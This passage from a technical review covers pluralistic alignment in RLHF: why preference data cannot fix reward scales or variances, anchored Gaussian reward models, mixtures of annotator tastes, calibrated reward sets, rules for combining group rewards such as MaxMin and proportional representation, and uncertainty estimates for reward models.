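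Shirali and colleagues proved that a broad class of estimators, including most practical learning methods, cannot consistently estimate from anonymous labels how much the reward difference between two responses varies across people. With just two labels from each annotator, the researchers could estimate that variance and use it to correct the training of a policy.

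## Why choices alone cannot fix a mean and a variance

The mean-and-variance model from the helpful-harmless experiment, also called a Gaussian reward model, predicts choices from each response's mean μ and standard deviation s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both standard deviations are 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the predicted probability is 0.76. If the means are 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 2, the fraction is 2/√8, which is also 0.71, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows that, in general, adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged.

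The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the scores by assumption, because it is equivalent to adding random noise of a fixed size to every score. The scores are then determined except for a constant that can be added to all of them.

### What the choices do determine

Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor does not change their ratios, so if one response's standard deviation is twice another's, it stays that way. A ranking by the 1% quantile does not change either, because μ − 2.33s changes by the same factor and constant for every response. The safety results that Siththaranjan and colleagues obtained with this quantile therefore do not depend on an arbitrary scale. Absolute values do depend on the scale, so a standard deviation of 2 means nothing by itself, a developer cannot compare the standard deviations of two separately trained models, and a rule that flags every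 response with s above 1.5 would flag different responses after a rescaling.

The choices determine even less when annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, as they usually do. Each prompt can then have its own factor and constant. A model could multiply the means and standard deviations by ten for a question about abortion and leave those for a recipe alone. Its predictions would stay the same, but the answers about abortion would appear ten times as divisive. Choices therefore cannot establish which prompts divide people more. The r² measure of hidden context has the same weakness, since it pools responses to different prompts. A neural network shares parameters across prompts, so training will settle on some relative scale between them, but the labels do not determine that scale.

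Within one prompt, a single pair yields one probability, which depends on the two variances only through their sum. With a gap of 1 between the means, standard deviations of 1 and 1 give the same 0.76 as standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.2. Three responses yield three probabilities but have four free quantities (three means and three standard deviations, less the constant and the factor). It takes at least four responses per prompt to have as many probabilities as unknowns. If two responses have equal means, the model predicts 50% whatever their standard deviations, so an evenly split vote on a pair contains no information about how divided people are.

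Graded votes offer one way to set the scale of the rewards. *Diverging Preferences* set its model's scale by fixing the reward differences that separate a tie from a slight preference and a slight preference from a significant one.

### Two thresholds per response

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* instead adds two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to each individual response. One records whether the response's utility reaches a lower threshold t₁, and the other records whether it reaches a higher threshold t₂. Together, they grade the response as bad, normal or good.

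Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response passes the two thresholds. Under the Gaussian model,

q₁ = Φ((μ − t₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((μ − t₂)/s)

Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then μ − t₁ = s z₁ and μ − t₂ = s z₂, and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s z₁

If the thresholds are −1 and 1 and a response passes them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.50, then z₁ is 0.99 and z₂ is 0. The standard deviation is 2/0.99, or about 2, and the mean is 1. Doubling both would change the passing probabilities to 0.77 and 0.60, so the labels rule out the rescaled version. The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so standard deviations can also be compared between prompts.

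The formula needs probabilities, and a few votes give only rough estimates of them. If four of five people pass a response at the lower threshold and three pass it at the higher one, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.4. If one of those three fails it instead, the formula gives 1.8. In practice, the reward model has to pool information from similar responses. The position of the thresholds also matters, because two thresholds that nearly coincide give almost the same label twice, and very extreme ones give the same label to almost every response.

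The researchers proved that the estimated means and standard deviations converge on the true ones at the rate

n^(−α/(2α + d))

where n is the size of the smaller dataset (comparisons or anchors), α measures how smooth the true functions are and d is the number of features that describe a response. This guarantee has little force for language models. With α = 2 and 4,096 features, the size Liu and colleagues list for LLaMA 7B, a hundred times as much data would reduce the error by 0.2%. The proof also treats the features as fixed, whereas the experiments train them.

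### Experiments on four datasets

The researchers trained reward models on 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from HelpSteer3 and 40,000 from PersonalLLM. In PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten existing reward models instead of people. The researchers turned the votes into soft labels, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, and discarded evenly split pairs. The baselines were Bradley-Terry with soft labels, Bradley-Terry with majority votes and a Gaussian model without anchors.

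For the anchored models, the researchers scored the quality of every response with either Skywork, an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters, or one of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The language models graded six qualities from 1 to 10, with instruction-following and factual correctness together making up half the total. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The training loss was the preference loss plus one tenth of the anchor loss.

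They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response counts as correct, and on the human-preference part of the PPE benchmark. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes that part as 16,038 labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of reward models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, first on RewardBench and then on PPE.

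| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority votes | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 / 55.6 | 58.6 / 56.2 | 48.1 / 56.8 | 67.0 / 56.8 | 55.6 / 56.2 | 58.6 / 55.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 / 57.3 | 73.5 / 57.4 | 68.7 / 56.3 | 74.9 / 57.4 | 73.5 / 56.7 | 72.7 / 56.9 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 / 59.0 | 64.8 / 59.0 | 65.7 / 58.0 | 71.6 / 60.2 | 70.0 / 58.3 | 71.5 / 59.0 |
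| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 / 57.5 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 70.6 / 57.8 | 71.7 / 58.8 | 71.7 / 58.2 | 70.3 / 58.4 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 / 60.4 | 69.0 / 59.9 | 78.3 / 60.9 | 82.9 / 61.3 | 80.7 / 60.5 | 83.1 / 61.0 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 / 60.4 | 85.1 / 60.0 | 88.2 / 60.4 | 88.0 / 61.5 | 88.8 / 61.8 | 87.6 / 61.3 |

On RewardBench, the best anchored model in each row beat the best baseline by 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The largest gain came where the baselines were very weak, with the soft-label Bradley-Terry model scoring below the 50% expected from guessing. On the human votes in PPE, the gains ranged from 0 to 1.4 points, and one accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

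The anchors also improved the predicted probabilities. For the larger model trained on HelpSteer2, negative log-likelihood on PPE was 0.732 for soft-label Bradley-Terry and 0.754 for the Gaussian model, both worse than always predicting 50% (0.693). The anchored models scored between 0.651 and 0.676. Bradley-Terry with majority votes scored 0.669, so soft labels did not help calibration in this case. On MultiPref, soft labels helped a great deal, scoring 0.663 against 0.911 for majority votes.

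Without anchors, the Gaussian model had no consistent advantage over soft-label Bradley-Terry. Across the six rows, the difference averages 0.4 points on RewardBench and zero on PPE. This agrees with Frick's 2025 result. Letting the variance differ between responses does not, by itself, seem to improve a reward model.

The researchers then used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to select responses from a 1-billion-parameter policy and to train that policy. Another reward model, UltraRM-13b, supplied the gold scores on 500 held-out prompts, and no people rated the outputs. The results are plotted as curves, without figures for the size of the gains. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 64, the anchored models had the highest gold scores, and the one with Skywork anchors did best. Choosing by a lower quantile instead of the mean raised the gold score further. They also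 trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The gold score soon fell under the Gaussian model and under Bradley-Terry with majority votes, but it stayed high under the anchored models.

The arbitrary scale complicates the PPO comparison. The researchers list a single KL coefficient of 0.02, and a fixed penalty restrains a policy less when the reward model's scores are further apart. Training on majority votes produced larger score gaps than training on soft labels. Some of the overoptimisation may therefore reflect a weaker effective penalty, unless another part of the training evened out the scores. Best-of-n sampling by the mean does not have this problem.

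### Identification or extra supervision

None of the baselines received the anchors. The anchored models learned from the human votes and also from Skywork or DeepSeek, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of a fixed scale from the benefit of a second teacher. The second teacher supplied a lot of information. With a quarter of responses graded bad, half normal and a quarter good, two responses drawn at random have different grades 62.5% of the time, and each of those differences also says which one is better. (The share is probably lower for responses to the same prompt, which tend to be more alike.)

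Skywork itself scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE, well above every reward model in the table. DeepSeek Pro scored 86.1% and 59.3%, and DeepSeek Flash 81.7% and 57.6%. Skywork's anchors gave the best or joint-best PPE accuracy in five of the six rows, as one would expect if the models trained on them were learning to reproduce its scores. But copying cannot fully explain the results, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek Flash anchors beat DeepSeek Flash itself on both benchmarks.

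Varying the number of anchors does not show whether they help by fixing the scale or by teaching the model what a good answer looks like. With half of them, the 1-billion-parameter models still beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench, which we would expect in either case. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same grades would be a fairer baseline. It could keep its fixed noise and learn from the thresholds in the same way. If it matched the anchored Gaussian model, the gain would have come from the grades.

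The learned standard deviations may also measure something other than human disagreement. The proof assumes that anchors and preferences come from the same distribution of utilities, as they do in the simulation. There, the anchored model recovered the true means and standard deviations, and it outperformed the ordinary Gaussian model even when 40% of the anchors were wrong. In the language experiments, each response has one score from one source, so its grade does not vary. A response graded normal is certain to pass the lower threshold and fail the higher one, which by the formula implies a standard deviation of zero. To the extent that the anchors set the learned standard deviation, it reflects how hard the teacher's grade is for the student to predict from the text. The soft labels still carry information about people, but they cannot fix the scale on their own.

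The researchers found that means and standard deviations were strongly correlated in the Gaussian model and less so with anchors. Anchors therefore make the standard deviation less redundant, but the researchers did not compare it with how much annotators disagreed about a response. The benchmarks do not test this either, since they compare predictions with one label per pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a similar quantity, a scale for each comparison, but does not assume that it recovers annotation noise. Its analysis finds that differences in response length can alter the fit even when the strength of preference stays the same.

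Human anchors would be a better test. Several people could grade each response, and the shares who passed it would estimate q₁ and q₂ directly. HelpSteer2's individual helpfulness scores come close to this. But people use rating scales differently, so their thresholds would vary. If a response's true standard deviation were 2 and people's thresholds had a standard deviation of 1, the formula would return 2.2.

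### Which types of people are in the population

Even a correct mean and variance for each response would not show which people share the same tastes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) examines when a developer can recover the mix of tastes in a population. In the paper's model, a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance or style, and people differ in their weights. Each person contributes a single choice, which follows the Bradley-Terry model with that person's scores.

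The mix of weights in a population is not identifiable from choices between two responses. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite set. Because the logistic function satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, every pair of responses splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody had any preference.

The same cancellation affects unequal splits. Suppose people differ only in how much they value detail, and that a short, a medium and a long answer contain 0, 1 and 2 units of it. In a divided population, 60% of people have a weight of 2 and 40% have a weight of −2. In a mostly indifferent population, 20% have a weight of 2 and 80% have a weight of 0. For any pair with a score difference of z under the weight of 2, the share choosing the more detailed answer is

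0.6σ(z) + 0.4σ(−z) = 0.4 + 0.2σ(z) = 0.2σ(z) + 0.8 × 0.5

The left side describes the divided population and the right side the indifferent one. They are equal for every possible pair, so new prompts and new responses would not help. Asking each person to pick the best of three does help. The chance of picking a response is then e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all three:

| | 60% want detail, 40% want brevity | 20% want detail, 80% indifferent |
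|---|---|---|
| Long preferred to short | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Long preferred to medium | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Medium preferred to short | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Long is best of three | 52.6% | 44.0% |
| Medium is best of three | 11.7% | 29.0% |
| Short is best of three | 35.6% | 27.0% |

The medium answer reveals the difference, because few people with a strong taste in either direction choose it.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem in econometrics. If infinitely many people each choose once among three or more responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of weights. Full rankings do too, since they include each person's favourite. The theorem requires that the reward be linear, that extreme weights be rare enough, that the features vary in every direction, and that people's tastes be unrelated to the prompts and responses they see. PRISM does not meet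 the condition about prompts, because participants wrote their own. Community Alignment, where annotators picked the best of four responses, comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions on its prepared prompts.

Their experiment used simulated people with three personality types, who chose phrases that described them. The first two types, each 30% of the population, had exactly opposite weights. An algorithm estimated how likely each person was to belong to each type and trained a separate policy for each type. With one choice between two phrases per person, accuracy on the opposed types was 51.5% and 55.0%. With one choice among three, it was 58.4% for both, while accuracy on the third type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training with the true types and plenty of data gave 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposed types, so most of the gap remained even though the types were identifiable in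 theory. A simpler clustering method also gained one or two points on the opposed types from the third option, which suggests that part of the improvement came from the extra information in a choice among three, not from resolving the ambiguity.

Many varied comparisons from the same person would also identify that person's weights, without any three-way choices. The person must make at least as many comparisons as there are features. A reward model can have thousands of features, while the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 choices. If people fall into a few types, each person can make fewer comparisons. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) grouped users by which items tended to win in their comparisons, then estimated one set of scores per group. With r types, n users and m items, their method needs on the order of r × max(m,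 n) × log m × log² n comparisons per type. If the types are equally large and there are more users than items, each user must make on the order of r² × log m × log² n comparisons, which grows slowly with the number of users. The method assumes a fixed list of items that many people compare, and chatbot responses don't form such a list.

According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), repeated comparisons by one person on the same task reveal how often that person would choose each option, and so how large the difference in utility is. Large public datasets rarely include such repeats. One from January 2024 has 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. With so few votes per person, a split vote can come from lasting differences between people, from views that a forced choice between two options cannot express,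 or from both. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how far choices alone can separate these explanations.

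## From divided preferences to a policy: calibrated sets of rewards and rules for combining them

A developer has to train a policy even if nobody knows why a vote split 2:1, and that policy will favour some people's choices over others'. One approach is to put off deciding whom to favour by keeping several rewards that together reproduce the split. Other approaches learn a reward for each group and combine these rewards by an explicit rule.

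### Sets of rewards that reproduce the votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent a population by a few reward functions with weights that sum to one. For any pair of responses A and B, they add up the weights of the functions that score A above B, regardless of the margin. The set is pairwise calibrated if this total equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The calibration error is the squared difference between the total and that share, averaged over pairs.

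Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B. A single reward has to rank one response above the other, so at best it predicts that 100% prefer A, with a squared error of (1 − 2/3)² = 0.11. Two equally weighted rewards that disagree predict 50%, which reduces the error to 0.03. Three equally weighted rewards match the annotators' split exactly if two of them rank A higher.

A perfectly calibrated set always exists, because a developer could in principle include every annotator's own reward with equal weight. Finding a small one is harder. Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfect set in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares. An approximate set needs at most

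k = 1/(4ε) rewards, rounded up, for an error of ε

The proof treats the rewards as an opinion poll of k randomly drawn annotators. If a true share p of annotators prefers one response in a pair, the share in the poll has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some draw must do at least as well as the average draw, so some set of k rewards has a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). By this formula, 25 rewards are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. With eight rewards, the bound is about 18 points, although a particular dataset may allow a much smaller error.

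They also proved a limit on how much weight a calibrated set can give to rewards that clash with most of the population. The limit is loose when people disagree a lot. In HelpSteer2 the majority averages 74% of the vote, so even the best single reward contradicts 26% of votes. With an error of 0.01, the theorem caps the combined weight of outlying rewards at half the total only if each one contradicts more than 118% of votes, which is impossible.

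### Training and testing the sets

In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the rewards one at a time. The first model learns from soft labels, and each later model learns from the remaining error, which is the observed share minus the current set's prediction. If the first model favours A on the 2:1 pair, the remaining error is −1/3, which pushes the next model towards B. After adding each model, they refit all the weights.

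They trained sets of eight models based on Llama 3 8B on four datasets: 9,413 pairs from MultiPref, 21,000 from HelpSteer2, 263,256 from PersonalLLM and 3,217 from TL;DR. Most TL;DR comparisons have only one label, so they kept those with at least two, which average 7.6 labels each. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four rewards had a lower error than a single reward could achieve even if it always chose the majority's favourite, and the gains levelled off at about six rewards.

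That benchmark is easy to beat on two of the datasets. If the majority's share is p, the best single reward has an error of (1 − p)², and always predicting 50% has an error of (p − 0.5)², which is lower by 0.75 − p. Two exactly opposite rewards would predict 50% for every pair without learning anything about the text. The majority averages 63% in MultiPref, so if the held-out prompts are typical, these two rewards would beat the benchmark there by 0.12. They would also beat it narrowly on HelpSteer2, but they would do slightly worse than it on PersonalLLM, where the majority averages 76%, and worse by 0.09 on TL;DR, where it averages 84%. The TL;DR result is therefore the best evidence that the sets learned which pairs divide people.

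A more demanding baseline would be a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same soft labels, which can predict a 2:1 split with a single score per response. The advantage of a set of rewards is clearest when majorities form a cycle. If three equally weighted rewards rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. A model that gives each response a single score cannot reproduce those shares.

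### What a calibrated set is for

Halpern and colleagues propose training one policy for each reward. A chatbot could then show the user several answers, merge them into one, let the user pick a policy, or choose a policy at random according to the weights. With the three rewards above, random choice would return A about two-thirds of the time, but not exactly, because a KL penalty leaves each policy some chance of giving the response its reward ranks lower.

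They used each reward to rank 100 responses from one language model to each of 50 prompts, rather than training these policies. The rankings differed, but the examples they selected differ more in emphasis than in opinion. All five top-ranked answers to the question of whether the Bible is based on facts were cautious and neutral. A single model's samples may contain few opposing views.

Matching every vote share also doesn't show that any reward in the set belongs to a real person. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B on one prompt and two-thirds prefer C to D on another. Both of these sets are perfectly calibrated:

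| | Reward 1 favours | Reward 2 favours | Reward 3 favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | A and C | A and C | B and D |
| Second set | A and C | A and D | B and C |

We cannot tell from anonymous vote counts which set of rewards matches the population. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any set that reproduces the votes, partly because they doubt that people's preferences stay the same across contexts. A user who picks "reward 3" because of its answer to the first prompt may therefore dislike its answer to the second.

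### One population under three rules

A developer who knows the groups can choose how to combine their rewards. Suppose 75% of people belong to group 1 and 25% to group 2, and each group values the reference model's usual response at zero.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Leaving out the KL penalty, three common rules produce three different policies:

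| Rule | Policy | Group 1 gets | Group 2 gets | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Always A | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Always C | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Each group's favourite in proportion to its size | A 75%, B 25% | 2.25 | 1 | 1.94 |

Maximizing the average reward produces the most total welfare and the highest expected reward for someone who doesn't know which group they will belong to, but it gives group 2 nothing. The worst-group rule protects group 2 but lowers the average reward by 0.25. The proportional rule gives both a lower average reward and a lower reward for group 2 than always giving C, but it requires only each group's size and favourite response.

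If group 2 valued B at 12 instead of 4, always giving B would produce the highest average. The worst-group rule would give A 80% of the time and B 20%, which is worth 2.4 to each group. The proportional policy would stay the same, so nobody would gain by exaggerating how much they value an option, but critics can object that the rule ignores how much is at stake.

### The case for the average, and what it requires

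Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is the natural rule for a single policy because choices determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 1 to all of group 2's scores would leave its choices unchanged. The average reward of every response would rise by 0.25, so A would still come first, but the worst-group policy would change from always giving C to giving A one-third of the time and C two-thirds of the time. They proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) always keep the same policy when such constants are added. Weighting each person equally gives the average.

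Despite the proof, the worst-group rule is still usable, but the developer has to supply a zero point, such as the value of the reference model's response, because the choices don't provide one. The average has a related weakness, because Bradley-Terry training measures rewards against the randomness in people's choices. A group that answers more consistently gets larger reward differences and more influence, even if its members don't care more.

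As in the college example, anonymous choices do not determine the average reward. Even if we know which group made each choice, very strong preferences are hard to measure. Under Bradley-Terry, group 2 picks B over A 98% of the time when it values B at 4, so its choices would hardly change if it valued B at 12.

Shirali and colleagues propose a partial correction that needs two labels from each person. They train a model to predict both labels together, then use it to estimate the probability that a person shown the same pair twice would choose A both times. In the 60/40 example, this probability is 0.6 for the divided population and 0.36 for the indifferent one. Subtracting 0.6² gives a variance of 0.24 in the first case and zero in the second. They convert this variance into a variance of reward differences and add it to the DPO loss.

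If every group labels every pair, a loss that uses only unanimous pairs can recover the groups' average reward difference exactly. Suppose two equally large groups have reward differences of 4 and −2 between two responses. When they agree, the odds that both chose the first response are e⁴ × e^(−2) = e², and half the exponent is the average difference of 1. However, the groups agree only 13% of the time, so the method discards 87% of the labels. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three groups, any direct loss of this kind can find the best policy only if it discards the disagreements. The alternative is to train a reward model for each group and average the scores.

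In a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three groups of equal size, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the policy with the highest average reward favoured those on either side. The correction moved DPO towards that policy.

For language models, they tested only the unanimous-pairs method. They relabelled HH-RLHF using three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. Averaged over five training runs, the reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and agreement for the ranking implied by the DPO policy rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they drew simulated votes for each pair until all three groups agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the extra labels this required. It also measures success by the average reward, so it can't show that averaging is better than another rule.

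### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced the worst-group objective to RLHF, taking it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. Their policy maximises

the lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

If the groups are unknown, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its own annotators and repeats both steps. During reinforcement learning, it updates the policy to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. *MPO* (2025) shows that this objective is equivalent to an ordinary weighted sum with the least favourable group weights. In the worked example, weighting the groups 60/40 instead of 75/25 would also select C.

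All the groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments were artificial. In the first experiment, which used GPT-2 and film reviews, a sentiment classifier chose the more positive text for an 80% majority, and the minority always preferred the shorter text. A single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The two groups' preferences did not directly conflict, since a review can easily be both positive and short.

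In the second experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators with different instructions, and the policy was Tulu 2 7B. After four rounds, the clustering method had put every annotator in the right group. On one pair of groups, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42% as the ratio of majority to minority annotators went from 1:1 to 10:1. Its accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

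Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare each trained policy's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent, first for the majority and then for the minority, on three pairs of groups:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
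| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher with MaxMin than with a single reward trained on 10:1 data. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the two rewards from equally large groups, and they list only one MaxMin result for each pair. A single reward trained on 1:1 data therefore seems to be the fairer comparison, and against it the minority gains 2 to 8 points and the majority 1 to 2. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

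*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) later retested MaxMin-RLHF, also varying the size of the minority. It found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. The policy is meant to help the worst-off group, but it relies on a reward model trained only on that group's few labels. The paper's alternative learns some features from every group's choices and gives each group its own weights on them.

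The comparison used film reviews and school maths problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted positive and fairly short text. For the maths problems, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones. The table gives the minority's average score for each method, and the last row is for policies trained on the true rewards.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
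|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Shared features helped small minorities on both tasks, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on the maths problems once the minority reached 15%. Mukherjee and colleagues designed the groups to have something in common, which favours their method. On maths, MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. The reported margins of error, at most 0.004 on that task, are too small to explain that drop. They probably leave out differences between training runs.

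The main objection to the rule is that it ignores group size, and better estimates would not resolve this. In the worked example, the rule would choose C whether group 2 made up 25% of people or 1%. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups, since splitting off a small group with extreme tastes could change the policy for everyone.

### The case for proportional representation

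Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that standard training can turn a 51/49 split into a policy that always gives the majority's answer. If two people in every hundred switched sides, the policy would then reverse completely. Under proportional representation, the same switch would change each answer's probability by two percentage points.

The exact rule requires the share of people who rank each response first, which pairwise shares do not determine. But that share cannot exceed the response's lowest share in any pairwise comparison. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to this upper limit. In the worked population, if everyone always chooses the response they value more, the limits are 75% for A, 25% for B and 25% for C. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. C gets 20% although nobody ranks it first, because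 the limits alone do not rule out that some people do.

They measured proportionality by dividing each response's probability by the share of people who put it first, then taking the lowest ratio. In the worked population, this is 60/75, or 0.8. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons but had a proportionality of 0. Their method won 60% of comparisons and had a proportionality of 0.49. Another setting moves the policy gradually between these extremes.

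The trade-off was less clear in a language model with 3 billion parameters. When simulated people ranked ten colours, the new method had a win rate of 62% and a proportionality of 0.09, compared with 86% and 0 for DPO. When GPT-4.1 simulated groups with different tastes in style, the win rates were almost equal (84.0% and 84.8%), and proportionality was 0.50 for the new method and 0.38 for DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker trade-off partly to GPT-4.1 misclassifying some responses.

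A method can be proportional without choosing at random. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) defines proportionality over many decisions. If a group makes up 25% of the population, a single fixed ranking should agree with that group's ranking on at least 25% of pairs. This definition also counts agreement about options below first place. But neither version of proportionality suits every question. A mistaken answer to a factual question shouldn't appear in a quarter of the replies just because a quarter of people believe it, and Halpern and colleagues suggest a neutral answer or a refusal for some highly contested subjects.

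### Who chooses the rule

Shirali and colleagues favour the average, but they call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) separates a model's ability to apply a rule correctly from the authority to choose one, since the highest-sum and worst-off rules can lead to different options from the same ratings. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about safety limits, which also remove some people's preferred answers. It recommends that researchers report who set each limit and whether the limit affects some populations more than others.

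## Uncertainty from limited data: ensembles, Bayesian heads and their effect on overoptimisation

Every rule for combining people's rewards depends on reward models that may be wrong. A score backed by 50 comparisons looks the same as one backed by 50,000. Training also moves the policy towards responses unlike those the annotators compared, and the reward model is most likely to make mistakes on such responses. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate each score's epistemic uncertainty and to steer policies away from responses with uncertain scores.

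### Four ways to estimate the uncertainty of a score

*RewardUQ* compares four methods. The first is an ensemble of heads. A language model with fixed weights turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, z, and K small networks (the heads) each turn z into a score. The heads start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons. Where the data determine the score, they should agree. With scores r₁ to r_K, the reward and its uncertainty are

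mean: r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

deviation: u = √( Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) )

The ETH researchers used 20 heads and penalised each head for moving far from its random starting weights, which keeps the heads from becoming too similar.

The second method uses the same formulas with an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the language model's layers process text, while the original weights stay fixed. Each adapter has its own scoring layer, so the ensemble members can differ in how they represent a response as well as in how they score it.

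Dropout at test time requires only one trained model. Dropout switches off a random part of a network's internal state, normally only during training. Here developers leave it on and score each response 20 times with different parts switched off. In RewardUQ's version, DPO trains a policy, and the reward comes from how much more probable the response is under that policy than under the reference model. The mean and deviation of the 20 scores replace r and u.

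The fourth method, a Bayesian linear head, multiplies each number in z by a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the best weights, and the Laplace approximation then treats the plausible weights as a normal distribution around them. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. Its width depends on the matrix

H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ describe the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets how strongly the weights are assumed to be near zero before any data arrive. The factor w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The uncertainty of a score is

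u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Suppose there is a single feature, λ is 1, and 99 training pairs each differ by 1 on that feature. Ignoring w, H is 100, so a response with z = 1 has an uncertainty of 0.1 and an extreme response with z = 5 has 0.5. Four times as much data would roughly halve both. RewardUQ also leaves out w, so that the matrix takes less computation to update. Since w is never more than 0.25, leaving it out at least halves the uncertainty wherever the data outweigh the initial assumption.

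All four methods then give bounds of

r − c × u and r + c × u

The researchers set c to 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The bounds therefore depend on a tuned setting and do not share a common confidence level, such as 95%.

RewardUQ calculates the lowest plausible probability that people prefer response A to response B from A's lower bound and B's upper bound, and the highest from A's upper bound and B's lower bound. If A scores 2 ± 0.5 and B scores 1 ± 0.5, the probability lies between 50% and 88%. This range may be too wide for similar responses, because an error in the model's weights would often raise or lower both scores together.

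### Why scores must be centred

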